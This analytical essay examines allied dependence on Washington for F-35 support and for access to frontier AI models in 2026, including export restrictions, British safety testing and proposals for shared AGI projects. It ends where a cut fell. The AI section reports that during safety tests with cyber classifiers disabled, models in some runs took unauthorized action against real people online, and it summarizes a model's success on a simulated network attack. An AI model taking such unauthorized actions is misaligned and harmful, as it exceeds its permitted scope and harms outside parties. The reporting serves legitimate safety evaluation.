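Turkey lost its F-35s before any reached Turkey. In March 2025, just after President Trump cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, Europeans began to ask what he might withhold from a NATO member, and whether Washington could also disable F-35s that allies were already flying.

In 2006, press reports claimed that the Americans could "switch off" British jets. The new version of the claim, that a "kill switch" could disable an F-35 remotely, seems to have begun as a rumor on social media, according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*. The German newspaper Bild reported on fears of "Trump's kill switch" on 8 March, and the next day the Financial Times asked whether the United States could switch off Europe's weapons. Questions submitted to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch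 parliament, cited both articles. One question was whether the government knew of cases in which the United States had restricted weapons it had supplied, for example through software locks or control of the supply chain.

### What the denials covered

By the time Bild published its article, Belgium and Switzerland had already responded to the rumor. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an article from The War Zone, collected the early replies. The program office's denial followed ten days later, and Britain did not answer a direct question until 2026:

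| Who replied | Date | What they said about a remote switch |
|---|---|---|
| General Frederik Vansina, Belgian chief of defense | 5 March 2025 | "We have no indication that this is possible" |
| Swiss defense ministry | 7 March 2025 | Nobody can block or remotely control the aircraft |
| Lockheed Martin | 8 March 2025 | Referred reporters to the Belgian and Swiss replies |
| F-35 program office | 18 March 2025 | "There is no kill switch" |
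| British Ministry of Defence | 3 February 2026 | Did not mention a switch |

No public evidence shows that such a switch exists. TWZ found none, and Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), told a House of Lords hearing that, as far as he could gather, there was no "hard" kill switch. His testimony appears in the International Relations and Defence Committee's *The UK's future relationship with the US* (2025).

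The denials do not prove that there is no switch. The program office would know if one existed, but it would also have good reason to deny it. Vansina said only that Belgium had no sign of one. The Swiss ministry was more definite in a statement that Lockheed Martin's *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently* reproduces in English, but Switzerland had not yet received an aircraft. Neither country could check the full source code for hidden functions.

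Bronk made the better argument that an enemy who discovered a built-in switch could use it against American F-35s. The United States could avoid this danger by putting the switch only in exported aircraft, but it would then have to maintain and test a separate version of the software. These drawbacks make a hidden switch unlikely, though not impossible.

Sophy Antrobus, a former Royal Air Force officer who gave evidence with Bronk, was more worried about accidents. She cited a Greek academic's point that, with so many organizations working on the F-35's software, one incompetent person could cause a serious failure. Bronk agreed that complexity added risk, but said thorough testing by the United States and then Britain reduced it.

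A member of the House of Lords asked what ministers made of reports of a kill switch. In the Ministry of Defence's *F-35 Aircraft* (2026), Lord Coaker, a defense minister, replied that Britain could operate its F-35s "at the time and place of the UK Defence's choosing" and could buy critical capabilities to be located in Britain, which did not answer the question. He repeated an answer from the previous December, published as the Ministry of Defence's *F-35 Aircraft* (2025). Both answers used the term "operational sovereignty", but neither mentioned upgrading the aircraft, which Bush and Blair had included in their 2006 promise.

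Coaker had gone further in July 2025, when he told the Lords that the government had "complete control over the operational use" of all British weapons. Lord Empey objected that weapons also need maintenance and renewal, UK Defence Journal reported. Coaker's statement about who gives the order to use an aircraft did not address Empey's concern about whether it would still be fit to fly.

### What Washington could withhold

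Most specialists thought Washington would not need a kill switch. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, said that foreign F-35s would "quickly be hobbled" without American maintenance, spare parts and computer networks. She said in Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) that the jets could still fly without software updates, but enemy air defenses would be much more likely to shoot them down.

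About a week before the program office issued its denial, TWZ asked it what authority and procedures the United States had for disconnecting a country from parts of the program. A spokesperson replied that the program had well-established agreements and strong partnerships, but did not describe any procedures.

None of the official replies said how long an ally could manage without support. The times below are rough estimates for a country that loses American help suddenly:

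| Support withheld | When the country would probably feel it | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft not yet delivered | Immediately | Turkey never received the jets it had paid for |
| American satellite links and intelligence | Within hours or days | The supplier can stop these services directly |
| Maintenance network | After about a month | The Pentagon's untested figure of 30 days offline |
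| Spare parts | Within weeks for some aircraft, and months for most of the fleet | Availability of only 44 to 56 percent with full support |
| New mission data | Within weeks or months | Bronk's evidence on how often Russian radars change |
| American munitions | When existing stocks run low | Depends on stocks and the intensity of fighting |
| New core software | After a year or more | No new combat capability in fiscal year 2025 |

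The estimate for spare parts is among the more reliable, because operators already run short even when Washington is trying to help. The Dutch government once told the Tweede Kamer that a shortage of engine parts had left fewer F-35s fit for use at Leeuwarden Air Base. A country without American support could take parts from some aircraft to keep others flying, but its usable fleet would shrink. It also could not repair everything itself. TWZ reports that many electronic units come sealed to satisfy export controls and operators have to return them to designated facilities for repair.

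How quickly mission data went out of date would depend on the enemy. Bronk said Russia operates more than 40 types of military radar and changes them weekly or monthly. A country could probably fly a short operation with its existing files, but they would be much less useful in a longer war.

Some countries could keep their mission data up to date for longer than others if Washington cut off only part of its support. Bronk said that Britain and Australia are allowed to modify their files much more than other partners, including Norway and Italy, but even Britain and Australia do this work in the United States. According to TWZ, American policy bars countries that use the US Air Force's support center from running independent tests elsewhere, although they pay the center's full cost. Smaller buyers might gain little from a laboratory of their own, because they lack the aircraft and analysts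 to collect and interpret foreign radar signals.

Losing core software updates would matter least at first. The program delivers them so late that an ally might not notice for some time that Washington had stopped sending them. Eventually the ally would miss out on new weapons and software fixes.

Washington could also combine these measures, or use one of them quietly. Unlike the use of a hidden switch, a late shipment of parts or a delayed mission data file could pass for one of the program's many ordinary problems. A country might not know whether it was being punished, which would make it harder to protest.

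### Tuinman's "jailbreak" remark

In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defense, a junior minister, suggested that an ally might not have to wait for American software. He was discussing on a BNR Nieuwsradio podcast whether European forces could change the F-35's software without American consent. He had dealt with parliamentary questions about the kill switch a year earlier, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Nordkamp* (2025).

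Tuinman first argued that the question mattered less than people thought, because the F-35 was a shared product and even without updates was better than other fighters. He then added what he said he "should never say": "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone." Jailbreaking a phone removes the manufacturer's restrictions so that its owner can install unapproved software. He did not explain how anyone would do this to an F-35. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, thought Tuinman might have been speaking figuratively about a future possibility.

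Outside specialists doubted the comparison. Ken Munro of the security company Pen Test Partners said that independent researchers cannot obtain an F-35 to study, so its weaknesses are very unlikely to become public. Thubron's *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"* (2026) reported that there is also a commercial market for ways to break into iPhones. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) called the claim impossible to verify from outside. Three days later the site published a more skeptical article, *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026), which argued that cryptography, the design of the aircraft's cybersecurity and the need for support all set strict limits on jailbreaking.

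None of them could show that Tuinman was wrong, since he may have known things they did not. But Trevithick's objection applies even if Tuinman was right. Unapproved software would not supply spare parts or new intelligence about enemy radars. Installing it could also lead Lockheed Martin to sue and Washington to cut off any remaining support. A country would therefore probably try it only after relations had collapsed, when it would already be short of parts and intelligence.

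Dutch members of parliament asked the government what Tuinman had meant. One asked whether a jailbreak was technically possible, whether the contracts allowed it and whether the cabinet was prepared to do it. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen* (2026), Derk Boswijk, Tuinman's successor, gave one reply to all three questions on 17 March. He did not say whether a jailbreak was possible, but said that Tuinman had been responding to a "very unlikely and undesirable situation" and had not called for breaking the F-35 agreements.

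Two members of the right-wing PVV, including its leader Geert Wilders, called the remark extremely stupid. They asked how much the Netherlands would lose if the Americans responded by withholding parts and maintenance. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Boon en Wilders* (2026), Boswijk refused to speculate and said the Netherlands still fully supported the program. The government could hardly say anything else, because the F-35 is now the only fighter the Dutch air force flies.

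### What governments decided to buy

Canada had more freedom to change course. When its government announced a review in March 2025, during a trade war with the United States, it had contracted for only 16 of the 88 F-35As it planned to buy. A spokesman for the defense minister said Canada was not canceling the contract but had to "do our homework". Portugal, which had not committed to any new fighter, also said it was reconsidering its options.

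The Canadian review was still unfinished in November 2026, according to *F-35 kullanacak müttefik ülkeler tedirgin* (Makas, 2026). By then an incident in Ukraine had revived the fear of a remote switch. On 14 October Ukrainian forces found that equipment using SpaceX's military satellite service lost its connection above about 160 kilometers an hour, a limit too low for drones chasing Russian attack aircraft. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, suggested that the US military and ultimately Trump controlled such limits, but Trump denied ordering them. This account comes from *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble* (Kauffmann, 2026), an opinion newsletter that relied on reports by the Associated Press and CBS News.

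Kauffmann saw the incident as a reason for Canada to consider the Swedish Gripen. It shows that someone far away can suddenly limit a service on which an ally's weapons depend. But the service was a satellite network, which its operator has to control to run it, so the incident is not evidence of a switch inside the F-35. The Gripen also has an American engine, so buying it would not free Canada from American controls.

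In August 2025, Spain's defense ministry said it would rely on the Eurofighter and a planned European successor instead of the F-35. Spain had never ordered the F-35, so it had no aircraft or contracts to give up.

In Switzerland the argument was mostly about money. *Faktenblatt Air2030*, a fact sheet from the Swiss procurement agency armasuisse, had stated that the contract covering the purchase price was binding. It also stated that Switzerland could not be fully independent of the manufacturer or its home country. The price later rose, and Lockheed Martin's list of August 2026 showed 30 aircraft for Switzerland, although the country had approved 36 in 2022. A draft press release from the defense ministry (VBS) proposed a way to reach 36 and included a request for a plan to expand the fleet to between 55 and 70 fighters.

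A Swiss parliamentary oversight committee criticized the ministry for negotiating without a clear mandate and leaving out the procurement agency's lawyers, apparently in the F-35 purchase. The government still went ahead with the purchase. Defence Industry Europe's *Switzerland confirms 2027 delivery of F-35A fighter jets* reported that the government expected deliveries to begin in mid-2027.

Other allies decided to buy more F-35s. In October 2025 Denmark announced plans to buy 16 more, for a total of 43, despite Trump's demands for control of Greenland, a Danish territory. Britain had said that summer that it would increase its order from 48 to 75, adding 15 F-35Bs and its first 12 F-35As, according to Westminster Brief's *UK weapons systems*. By planning to use the F-35As in NATO's nuclear mission, Britain was choosing to depend on the United States for another task, because the aircraft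 would carry American bombs that remain in US custody until Washington authorizes their release.

These decisions suggest that existing commitments mattered more than the rumor. The countries that considered leaving had signed few contracts or none, while Denmark and Britain already had pilots, bases and maintenance crews for the F-35 and would have had to pay for another set of each to operate a second type of fighter. Even Turkey, which knew from experience that Washington could withhold the aircraft, was trying to rejoin the program.

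### The American report that Britain had not seen

Allies also depend on Washington for information about the program's progress. GAO had published a review of the F-35 every year for more than two decades. It completed the 2026 edition, on production and modernization, but the Pentagon marked it "Controlled Unclassified Information", a label that restricts distribution of unclassified documents. A GAO spokesperson told The Hill in July that there was "no current plan" to release it to the public. The Pentagon declined to comment, so its reasons are unknown.

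In September a British member of parliament asked whether the Ministry of Defence had seen the report. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, said it had not (Allison, 2026, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*). Britain has staff in the program office and a seat on the governing board, so the ministry may have learned many of the report's facts in other ways. Some of those facts also became public through testimony and GAO's separate report on maintenance.

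The report's absence may matter more to people outside government. In the previous edition, published in September 2025, GAO found that Lockheed Martin had delivered all 110 of its 2024 aircraft late, by an average of 238 days. Within weeks, Antrobus cited those figures to the House of Lords as evidence that even the US government struggled to keep the program on time. British legislators need such evidence to judge whether their own ministry or the Americans are responsible for the delay to Britain's missiles, and no British auditor has the same access to Lockheed Martin.

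### Whether the dependence is acceptable

Bronk and Antrobus thought that Britain should stay in the program. Bronk said the F-35 was "in a completely different league" from any other combat aircraft in Europe. He said that France and Sweden, which had refused to buy American fighters, could get more aircraft for the same money but lacked any serious ability to get through strong air defenses such as Russia's. A few F-35s could also help older fighters survive on the same mission. A country that bought a less capable aircraft to be independent might therefore lose more pilots in an actual war.

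The United States also depends on its allies. Antrobus said the program would not work properly if any partner left, so Washington had little interest in restricting one. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer quoted by TWZ, noted that BAE Systems earned 42 percent of its 2023 revenue in the United States and 26 percent in Britain. He meant that the two countries depended on each other, but a company with that much American business would also have a strong reason to oppose a British decision to stop supplying parts. Tuinman had made a similar argument using British Rolls-Royce engines, a poor example because the American company Pratt & Whitney makes the main engine for every F-35.

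Turkey's removal shows that Antrobus overstated the case. The program survived the loss of a partner, though it could not replace all the Turkish suppliers at once. Mutual dependence gives Washington a reason to avoid a dispute and gives an ally some leverage in one. Washington still has more leverage, since an ally may feel the loss of support within weeks.

Bronk's main argument was that Britain relied on the United States for so much else that the F-35 was not its most urgent problem. If Washington wanted to stop Britain fighting, it could also withhold munitions, satellite communications and help with electronic warfare. He thought Britain could not prepare within a decade to fight a war that the United States opposed, and would do better to prepare for one in which the Americans sent supplies but did not fight. To do this, it should buy more munitions and learn to destroy Russian air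 defenses without the Americans. In RUSI's *If there is a ‘kill switch’ in the F-35* (2025), he added that complete independence was "not something that can be achieved by just buying different jets".

Bronk's argument is a good reason to keep the F-35 but a weaker reason to buy more of them. Each new purchase adds to the dependence he describes and uses money that could reduce it. His argument also concentrates on a complete break with Washington. A limited disagreement seems more likely, in which the United States remains an ally but delays the mission data for an operation it dislikes. Even an ally with its own munitions and satellites could then be stuck, because it would have nowhere else to make those data files.

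Britain, Italy and Japan are trying to reduce their long-term dependence by developing their own fighter, the Global Combat Air Programme. Bronk said that Britain mainly wanted to preserve its ability to design combat aircraft, but that Trump's policies had made it politically harder to argue against the project. He estimated that it would cost the three countries £80 billion to £100 billion in total. They hope to have the first aircraft ready for service from about 2035, a date he called ambitious. All three will keep flying the F-35 until then.

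## How allied governments get access to frontier AI, and what has been proposed

Britain, Italy and Japan can try to reduce their dependence on the F-35 by building another fighter. They would find it much harder to build their own frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. The United States controls about 75 percent of the world's computing capacity for AI, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a plan from Oxford. An ally that wants the best models usually has to ask an American company for access, and in 2026 the American government began to intervene in those companies' decisions.

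### From an interface to the weights

A trained model consists largely of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. To write an answer, a computer converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer, to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It chooses one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model anywhere and change its behavior by training it further.

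A company can give a government a good deal of use without giving it the weights:

| Degree of access | Where the model runs | What the government can change | Can the company end access at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | Company's or cloud provider's computers | Its own instructions and software | Yes |
| Use with safeguards removed, for testing | Usually the same | The same, but it also sees answers that filters would block | Yes |
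| Hosted fine-tuning | The same | The model's behavior, within limits the company sets | Yes |
| Sealed copy on local hardware | The government's own data center | Whatever the company's tools allow | Not if the copy can run offline |
| The weights themselves | Wherever the government chooses | Anything it has the skill to change | No |

Ordinary users send text to the company's computers and receive text back. Separate programs called classifiers check the requests and answers, and can block content such as help with hacking. A tester who wants to know what the model itself can do may ask the company to switch the classifiers off. The model may still refuse some requests, because the company has usually trained it to do so.

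In hosted fine-tuning, the government supplies examples of the work it wants done and the company trains the model on them. The company can store the result in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Suppose one layer is a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers. A common kind of adapter keeps that grid fixed and adds to it the product of two thin grids, one of 10,000 by 16 and the other of 16 by 10,000. Training changes only the thin grids, which hold 320,000 numbers, about 0.3 percent as many as the full grid. The government gets a model suited to its work, but the company still holds the original weights and usually the adapter.

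A sealed copy runs on the government's own servers, but encryption and special hardware are meant to stop anyone there from reading the weights. If the copy doesn't need to contact the company, it keeps working after a dispute. The copy doesn't change unless the company sends a new version.

Testers use different names for some of these degrees of access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) call it black-box access when a tester can only ask a model questions and see its answers. Grey-box access also lets the tester see some of the model's internal calculations. White-box access includes the weights, training data and development records. Their study concerns private and academic testers, but the risks they list, such as theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that outlasts the test, would also worry a company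 dealing with a foreign government.

### What British testers get

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

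The AI Security Institute's work on an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, shows how this access can be used. Its paper *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the testers could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

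The testers could have obtained all of these results by giving the model tasks and recording what it did. There is no public sign that AISI has held the weights of a closed American model. However, Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in July AISI was using Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that were not commercially available. AISI said it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the cyber classifiers disabled. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that OpenAI also switched them off for AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra.

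Removing safeguards makes testing more informative but more dangerous. In the July tests, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten runs a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. An American official who wanted to limit foreign testing could cite this incident, although American companies had similar accidents in their own tests.

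AISI did not publish the terms on which Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview. AISI's access generally depends on voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in 2025, but neither was legally binding, so a company could stop supplying new models without breaking a contract.

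Permission to test a model is also different from permission to use it in government work. The British government does some testing and also uses some models in its own work. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that two government pilot projects used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in official systems.

### Eighteen days without Mythos

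The American government had no settled procedure for deciding which foreigners could use a frontier model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that let companies submit new models for government review before release. The review could last up to 30 days, and the order expressly did not create a mandatory license, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, American officials would see each model before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold would determine which models qualified.

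Ten days later the Commerce Department used a compulsory power instead, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, citing national security. RUSI adds that the two sides disagreed about an apparent flaw in the models' safeguards that adversaries might exploit. These controls are separate from ITAR, but under both, an American company can "export" technology by showing it to a foreigner inside the United States. The ban therefore covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

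The National Disclosure Policy, which governs releases of F-35 technology, requires officials to consider each recipient country separately. The June directive, by contrast, treated British and Russian testers alike. Some foreign organizations may have been able to keep using the older Mythos Preview, which the directive did not explicitly mention.

Washington restored access for American organizations first, allowing more than 100 "trusted" companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 in late June, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed a license, Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access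 again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

The episode alarmed governments that had expected at least a warning. At a meeting in Seoul, delegates from national AI safety institutes asked for access to relevant American information before any similar action, according to Yoo (2026), *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

### Britain loses its early access and regains it

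Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of early access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had told AISI that no organization outside the United States had the model, but did not publicly explain why.

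Part of the explanation came later that month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the same official saying this was American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

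That is hard to reconcile with Britain's experience. According to a government spokesperson in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the beginning of September. Either American officials did not apply the policy consistently or they had already finished with Astra. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the September news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. But if the White House had asked Anthropic not to share the model, the decision was only partly the company's.

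In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was included. Narayan had reportedly lobbied Washington for the change. When Bloomberg asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

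He had reason to be cautious, because by 13 October the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and wrote that it was unclear whether the system prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain had regained access through ministers' conversations and had no published rule to cite the next time.

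### How other governments fared

European institutions had less access than Britain from the start. In April Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed it was talking to Anthropic about the Mythos model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, BSI had learned something about how the model worked but could not test it.

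Anthropic invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join Project Glasswing, a program that lets selected organizations use Mythos to find weaknesses in software. After the June directive, Anthropic told ENISA that access was no longer possible, as Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported. ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, when Mythos 5.1 was already out.

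| Government body | Model | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Britain | Mythos Preview | Tested in April |
| BSI, Germany | Mythos Preview | In talks in April, without access for testing |
| ENISA, European Union | Mythos, through Project Glasswing | Invited, then refused in June |
| European Commission | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Had access by July |
| AISI, Britain | GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release in September |
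| AISI, Britain | Mythos 5.1 | Not supplied before release |
| ENISA, European Union | Mythos 5 | Supplied in September |
| AISI, Britain | Gemini 4 Argon | Testing confirmed in October |

Britain probably has a better record partly because AISI can offer developers expert testing in return for access to their models. AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, which makes that testing possible. This did not help Britain in June or September, when the obstacle was the American government or a company following its wishes.

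Some governments have asked for a say in the rules as well as access to the models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls so that everyone applied similar standards. The American government had not publicly offered them such a role.

### Selling the system and controlling the chips

The administration that restricted these models also wants other countries to buy American AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centers, models and applications, and the government can help finance those it selects. The order did not require companies to include the model weights, so a country could buy a package, have the data center at home, and still run the models on the supplier's terms.

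Even a government that had the weights would need chips to run them, and Washington controls many of those too. In November 2026 it issued a rule to keep companies from China and other restricted countries from getting around chip controls by renting computers elsewhere, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers need a license if they know a data center will provide such a company with more than a set amount of computing power, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The limit is roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chips in 2023.

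Data centers in allied countries can still buy American chips under the rule, but they have to tell suppliers who their customers are. If a data center refuses, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. Shipments to five countries need a license regardless, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. One of the five is Singapore, which is allowed to buy the F-35. The rule also abolished an earlier system that sorted countries into tiers for access to chips, so the United States no longer publishes such a ranking.

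Allies have responded by both cooperating with Washington and looking for alternatives. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and minerals, in the same month that Washington cut off their access to Mythos. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Britain is spending £1.6 billion on its own AI companies and hardware, far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars the largest American technology companies are investing each year.

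### Proposals for a shared project

Middle-sized countries that cannot afford a frontier model alone might build one together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes this for "bridge powers", its term for countries other than the United States and China. It argues that these countries could produce frontier models together, and that their sovereignty and security depend on doing so. They would own the result, and no American official could switch it off. This would be hard because, by the plan's own figures, countries other than the United States and China have only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The members would have to devote a large part of that to one project, or buy many more chips, mostly from American companies.

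Other proposals would include the United States. Most of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and they borrow their rules from older international bodies:

| Proposal | Who pays | Who votes | Who holds the weights | What members receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Member countries, by buying shares | Members in proportion to their shares, with 52 percent for the United States | Members share control | Part-ownership of the project and votes to match |
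| Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) | Member states together | Member states | The consortium | A fair share of the benefits |
| "CERN for AI", on CERN's rules | Members, roughly by national income | One vote for each country | Not settled | Shared facilities and results |

Intelsat was an international organization that built and owned a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as a neglected alternative to the models scholars usually suggest, which are CERN (the European physics laboratory) and the Manhattan Project (which built the first atomic bombs). Its main argument is that people will probably use AGI mostly for business, as they used the satellites, and less for war or science. It concludes that the Intelsat model usefully complements the others.

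A later and more detailed proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, includes a draft treaty. A small group of democracies would found the project, and its members would ban the training of frontier models outside it. The aim is to create a monopoly strong enough to slow development when necessary, without letting the leading country use AGI to become a dictatorship. The United States might accept partners to share the cost.

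An American share of 52 percent would make it easier for the United States to join but would weaken the other members' protection, because the United States could win any vote that needed only a simple majority. The other members would have to rely on rules that required a larger majority, or on their share of control over the weights and computers. That control would protect them only if the United States could not run the model without them, which is the part of the plan an American government would find hardest to accept.

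A reader of the forum version, *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, objected instead that a multinational project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could outweigh the project's other advantages. Forethought's plan calls for strong information security, but every additional country with a share of control would give spies another target.

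Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC in 2023 as the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on such development by everyone else. This would settle who holds the weights, because no rival model of the same power would exist. However, the United States and China would have to stop their own companies from developing such models. The three did not try to show that this was politically feasible.

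"CERN for AI" is a name for several plans, from a European research center to a worldwide safety laboratory. CERN's voting rule would give a small member far more influence than the Intelsat model would. But CERN publishes its scientific results openly, and an AI project that published its model weights would give them to every government, including those that had paid nothing. A project that kept its weights secret would need rules that CERN does not have.

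Another approach is to leave development to private companies and encourage governments and investors in many countries to buy shares in them. This would be easier to arrange quickly, but shareholders could receive profits without being able to use the most powerful model. If the US government blocked exports again, a British shareholding in Anthropic would not restore AISI's access.

The F-35 is not among the usual precedents for sharing AI, and if anyone has proposed the program as a model, the proposal has attracted too little attention to have recognizable critics. Advocates of the Intelsat model would probably object that the F-35 is a weapon, whereas AGI would have mainly commercial uses. That objection has been weaker since June 2026, when the American government restricted two commercial models on national security grounds and treated its allies' access as something it could suspend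 overnight.

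## What F-35 terms would mean for a shared AI system

An AI program on F-35 terms would let partner countries use a common model and adapt it to their own needs, while an American developer kept the weights. Most parts of the aircraft's software have a rough equivalent in such a program:

| F-35 | Shared AI system | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Weights and training code | The developer |
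| Compiled core software | A sealed copy of the model | The partner, which could run it but not read it |
| Mission data files | Adapters, written instructions and national documents | The partner |
| Israel's added software | National programs that send requests to the model | The partner |
| Maintenance data | Usage logs | Whoever runs the computers |
| Block 4 and other upgrades | New versions of the model | The developer, on its own schedule |

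Weights resemble source code less closely than the table suggests. An F-35 operator receives a compiled program, which it can run but would find very hard to change. A model has no equivalent of this compiled form, because engineers train it further by changing the same numbers that are used to run it. But a government with the weights could not read them as an engineer reads source code, because no single weight corresponds to a rule. Holding the weights would help a partner test for hidden behavior, but the partner could not rule it out by inspecting them.

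### Adapting the model without changing its core

Suppose Norway's coast guard wants the shared model to draft reports on ships that linger near undersea cables. It could start by using ordinary software to search a Norwegian database for the cable routes and the ship's past voyages, then add the results to the request. Staff could also write standing instructions, for example to flag any ship that has switched off its position transmitter. Neither step changes the model's weights, and both are about as routine as adding a known radar to an F-35 mission data file.

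Documents and instructions work less well for judgments that officers find hard to put into words. If the coast guard has 5,000 old reports with senior officers' corrections, engineers could train an adapter on them to teach the model those judgments. If the coast guard wants the model to interpret raw sonar recordings, which the model wasn't designed to accept, it will probably have to ask the developer for a new version and wait.

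The usual kind of adapter, which adds the product of two thin grids to the fixed weights, follows a short formula:

W' = W + BA

W is one grid of the original weights, B and A are the two thin grids, and W' is the grid the model uses once the adapter is in place.

A grid W of 8,192 by 8,192 weights holds 67,108,864 numbers. If B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, each holds 131,072 numbers, so the adapter holds 262,144, or 0.39 percent as many as W. Engineers call the shared dimension, here 16, the adapter's rank, and doubling it doubles the adapter's size.

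A low rank saves space by restricting the changes an adapter can make. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. If B is (1, 2) and A is (3, 5), their product has the rows (3, 5) and (6, 10), and the second row is twice the first. No B and A at rank 1 could produce the rows (3, 5) and (1, 0), because neither is a multiple of the other. A higher rank allows more varied changes.

This restriction matters less than one might expect. *LoRA Without Regret*, a paper from the American AI company Thinking Machines, reported that adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning, even when the adapters were small. (LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the technical name for this method.) In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A score carries little information, so a small adapter can hold what the model learns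 from it. Adapters attached only to the model's attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, did worse.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave very different structures in the weights, and questioned whether the two methods produce equivalent results. A partner therefore has reason to test an adapter on more than the task it was trained for. But Norway's coast guard could probably get most of the specialization it wanted without being able to change W.

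### Who has to hold what

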